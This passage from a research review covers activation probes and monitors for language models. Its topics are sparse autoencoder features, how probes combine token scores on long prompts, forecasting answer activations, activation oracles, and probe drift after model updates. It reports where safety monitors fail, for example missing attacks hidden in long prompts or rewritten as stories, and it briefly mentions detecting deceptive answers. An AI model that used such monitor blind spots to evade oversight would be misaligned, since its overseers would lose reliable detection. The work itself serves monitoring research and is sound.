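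All these methods require knowing the mechanism first. Researchers have studied the name task in detail, but for the multiple-choice questions Huang and colleagues knew only how models select an option, not how they work out which option is right, and the advantage there was much smaller. The ten changes also kept the task the same, altering only its wording, language or layout. Forecasting whether a model will deceive a user or call a tool would require knowing how it makes that decision, which would be much harder to find out.

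### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders, which Tatsat and Shater used for their tool probes, offer a way to get features without studying each task. They turn an activation h into a much longer list of features f and then reconstruct h from the list:

f = g(A·h + a), ĥ = B·f + b

The function g sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the offsets a and b so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h while only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one recognisable concept. The autoencoder learns from a large body of unlabelled text, so its features don't depend on the quirks of a probe's small training set.

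In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this on answerability (whether a question can be answered from the available information). They used existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2, with about 131,000 features each. They searched for single features that predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and trained ordinary linear probes on the same examples for comparison.

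The best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, and the linear probe about 90%. On new datasets, neither was reliably better:

- On similar questions about short passages, a few of the top features matched the linear probe.
- On equations, where an unanswerable case has an unknown variable, several features and the linear probe did well at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20.
- On questions about a person's age, where the person was either a famous actor or an invented name, some features did fairly well but the linear probe did badly.
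- On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the features did badly.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found single features that classified it with more than 80% accuracy. At layer 20, the good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the actors differed from the ones they had found with SQuAD. The features were learned without labels, but the search used labels to choose among 131,000 of them, so it could easily pick one that only works on SQuAD. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on new data.

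Heindrich and colleagues trained ten linear probes on different samples of SQuAD. The probes learned similar directions, but their accuracy on the new datasets varied a lot. A transfer score from one probe may therefore depend as much on the training sample as on the method.

Answerability may also be too broad a target. A passage that lacks a fact, an equation that lacks a number and a name the model doesn't recognise are different problems, and the model might not represent them with one feature. Predicting whether the model will decline would require different labels, since a model can answer an unanswerable question.

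### Long inputs and scattered evidence

A probe that reads more than one token needs a rule for combining the tokens' scores, and a rule that works on short inputs can fail on long ones. Suppose a linear probe gives a score of 10 to each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to every other token, and flags a prompt if the average score is above 0. If the prompt containing the request is 500 tokens long, the average is 0.1 and the probe flags it, but at 900,000 tokens the average is about −0.999 and the probe misses the request.

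Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 500 tokens causes a false alarm 0.05% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises for their cyberattack probes on Gemini. The one they selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, with more weight on the tokens the probe has learned to attend to, and uses the highest average. A single odd token is less likely to trigger the probe, but a short harmful passage still can. They trained all the probes in the table only on short prompts and conversations.

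| How the probe combines tokens | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | False alarms, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest moving average of a linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
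| Highest window of weighted scores | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The window design largely solved the long-prompt problem without compute-heavy training on long prompts. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe that was trained on them. A system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote and tested probe designs found one with an error of 2.53%.

Progress on multi-turn conversations is less clear. The two designs that missed few of these attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations about security, so their thresholds may simply have been too low for conversations. The false-alarm rates there are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the window design's 11.5% and the attention probe's 3.3% differ by only five conversations. The window design also missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten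 as stories, about the same as the attention probe. A new rule for combining tokens can fix errors caused by an input's length, but it doesn't help a probe detect a kind of attack missing from its training data.

Not all of this applies to predicting a choice. A probe that reads the last token before the answer may avoid the problem of averaging, because that token already combines information from the whole prompt. A probe that reads a long chain of thought or an agent's history would still have the problem, but taking the highest score would be risky there because a choice can change. If a model considers deleting a file and then decides against it, the highest score may come from when it was considering the deletion, and no later token can lower that score. This problem doesn't arise when detecting a harmful request in the input, because the request is still there whatever follows.

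Kramár and colleagues also used a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a fallback. When they sent it the 8% of prompts with the least decisive probe scores, the probe and Gemini together made fewer errors than either alone. A choice probe has a simpler fallback, which is to let the model answer, as in Ashok and May's conformal scheme.

### Forecasting the answer's activations

One could forecast the activations that the model will have while it answers, instead of a single label. Any probe that works on finished answers could then be applied to the forecast. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained networks to do this for Qwen3.5-9B. They had the model answer 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations four times each and averaged the layer-18 activations over each answer. They then trained the networks to predict the mean of the four averages from the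 activations on the prompt.

They measured success with R², which compares the forecast with always guessing the overall average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0. The two new datasets in the table are WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

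| Forecast | New chatbot prompts | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, from the last prompt token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Nonlinear, from the whole prompt | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |

The linear forecast did better with little training data but soon stopped improving, while the nonlinear one kept improving up to 500,000 prompts. The transfer is unusually good for a method that used no data from either new dataset, but R² counts every kind of variation equally. Answers vary greatly in topic, language and format, which are fairly easy to predict from the prompt. If the difference between honest and deceptive answers made up 2% of the total variation, a forecast could reach an R² of 0.98 without any information about that difference.

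He and Jiralerspong therefore also tested whether the forecasts help predict behaviour. They trained linear probes on real WeirdChat answers to detect things such as deception and unsafe replies, then applied them to forecast activations for other WeirdChat prompts. The nonlinear forecast beat a direct prediction from the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviour, sometimes only slightly. But for this test they had added WeirdChat prompts to the forecaster's training data too. So they showed that activation forecasts transfer to new datasets and help predict behaviour on a familiar one, but they didn't test whether the forecasts help predict behaviour on a new dataset.

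Rare behaviour is also hard to predict from the average activation, which hardly changes if a model deceives the user in one answer out of a hundred. He and Jiralerspong also trained networks to forecast the whole spread of possible answers, but these didn't consistently predict behaviour better than the average did. The spread was also harder to forecast on new data. For one type of network, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual spread fell from 0.83 on chatbot prompts to 0.61 on WeirdChat, where the forecast spread was about twice the actual spread.

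Another of their experiments provides a strong text-only baseline. It forecasts Qwen3.5's answer activations from the prompt activations of Qwen2.5, an older model with access only to the text. With 100,000 training prompts, R² was 0.806, compared with 0.856 using Qwen3.5's own activations. For Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846. Another model's prompt activations can therefore account for most of what the forecasts capture, much as another model's activations could predict most of a model's successes and failures.

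### Asking for the forecast in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, rather than to predict a fixed label as a probe does. It is usually a further-trained copy of that other model. In the set-up described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and researchers insert one activation from the other model at each placeholder. In principle, someone could ask "Will the model refuse?" without training a probe for refusal.

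*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports successful transfer to seven classification datasets that were not in the training data. But some of these datasets involve identifying a text's language or a news story's topic, which are properties of text the model has already read.

The results are much worse when the answer isn't in nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three such tasks, and they were at or near chance on all of them:

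- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model has written any of it
- recognising reasoning that justifies the answer a user prefers without mentioning the user
- identifying what information is missing from a logic puzzle

On the arithmetic problems, the oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. The arithmetic task is the closest of the three to forecasting an answer, though some other methods might fail on it too.

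According to the study, an oracle can appear to succeed in two ways. Most of its training consists of predicting the text near an activation, so it can reconstruct that text and answer from it. Checking for this requires test questions whose answers aren't in the nearby text. The oracle is also a capable language model and may answer from its own knowledge, which one can check by asking the same question without the activations. The oracles did show some signal on tasks closer to their training, such as choosing between plausible reasons why a model had changed course.

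The activations may still contain the information despite these failures, since a trained probe might read something that an oracle can't put into words. The researchers think the limitations look fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes tests closer to forecasting, such as predicting what a model would answer if interrupted while reasoning and whether it is about to revise its reasoning.

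### When the model is updated

Developers often change a model after someone has built a probe for it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among harmless ones that sound similar. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after twelve kinds of update to the models. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

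| Update | Share of tests with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices | 43% |
| The same kind of fine-tuning on a quantised model | 54% |

The probes for personal information performed much worse in 57% of tests, while those for unsafe requests did so in only 8%. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the models but had moved away from the old direction.

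Duan found a method for repairing probes that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, so the old probe can take the mapped activations as input. By a standard based on AUROC, this repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tested it.

Updates can also disrupt thresholds. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probes to updated public models. The false-alarm rate rose to 15.1% in the worst of 18 tests, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any test with such a serious rise. In one group, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the other group, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by at least half in one. The groups differed in both update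 type and prompt format, so it isn't clear which caused the difference in results.

In the first group, rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts and choosing a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, on average. Mapping the activations as Duan did, with one common type of map, still left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case that Shire and Kim tested. Someone who uses such a map should therefore also reset the threshold.

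The two studies differ on how often AUROC falls. This may be partly because Duan tested every probe at six layers, including some where the probe was weaker, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer they had selected. Duan's fine-tuning also targeted specific behaviours, and nearly half of the large drops were in probes for personal information.

A choice probe would have an additional problem, because a harmful request is still harmful after an update, but the model may now refuse a request that it used to accept. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones could then make the probe accurately predict the old model's choice rather than the updated model's. The remedy is to run the updated model on a few hundred prompts, compare its choices with the old probe's forecasts, and retrain the probe on the new choices if too many forecasts are wrong.
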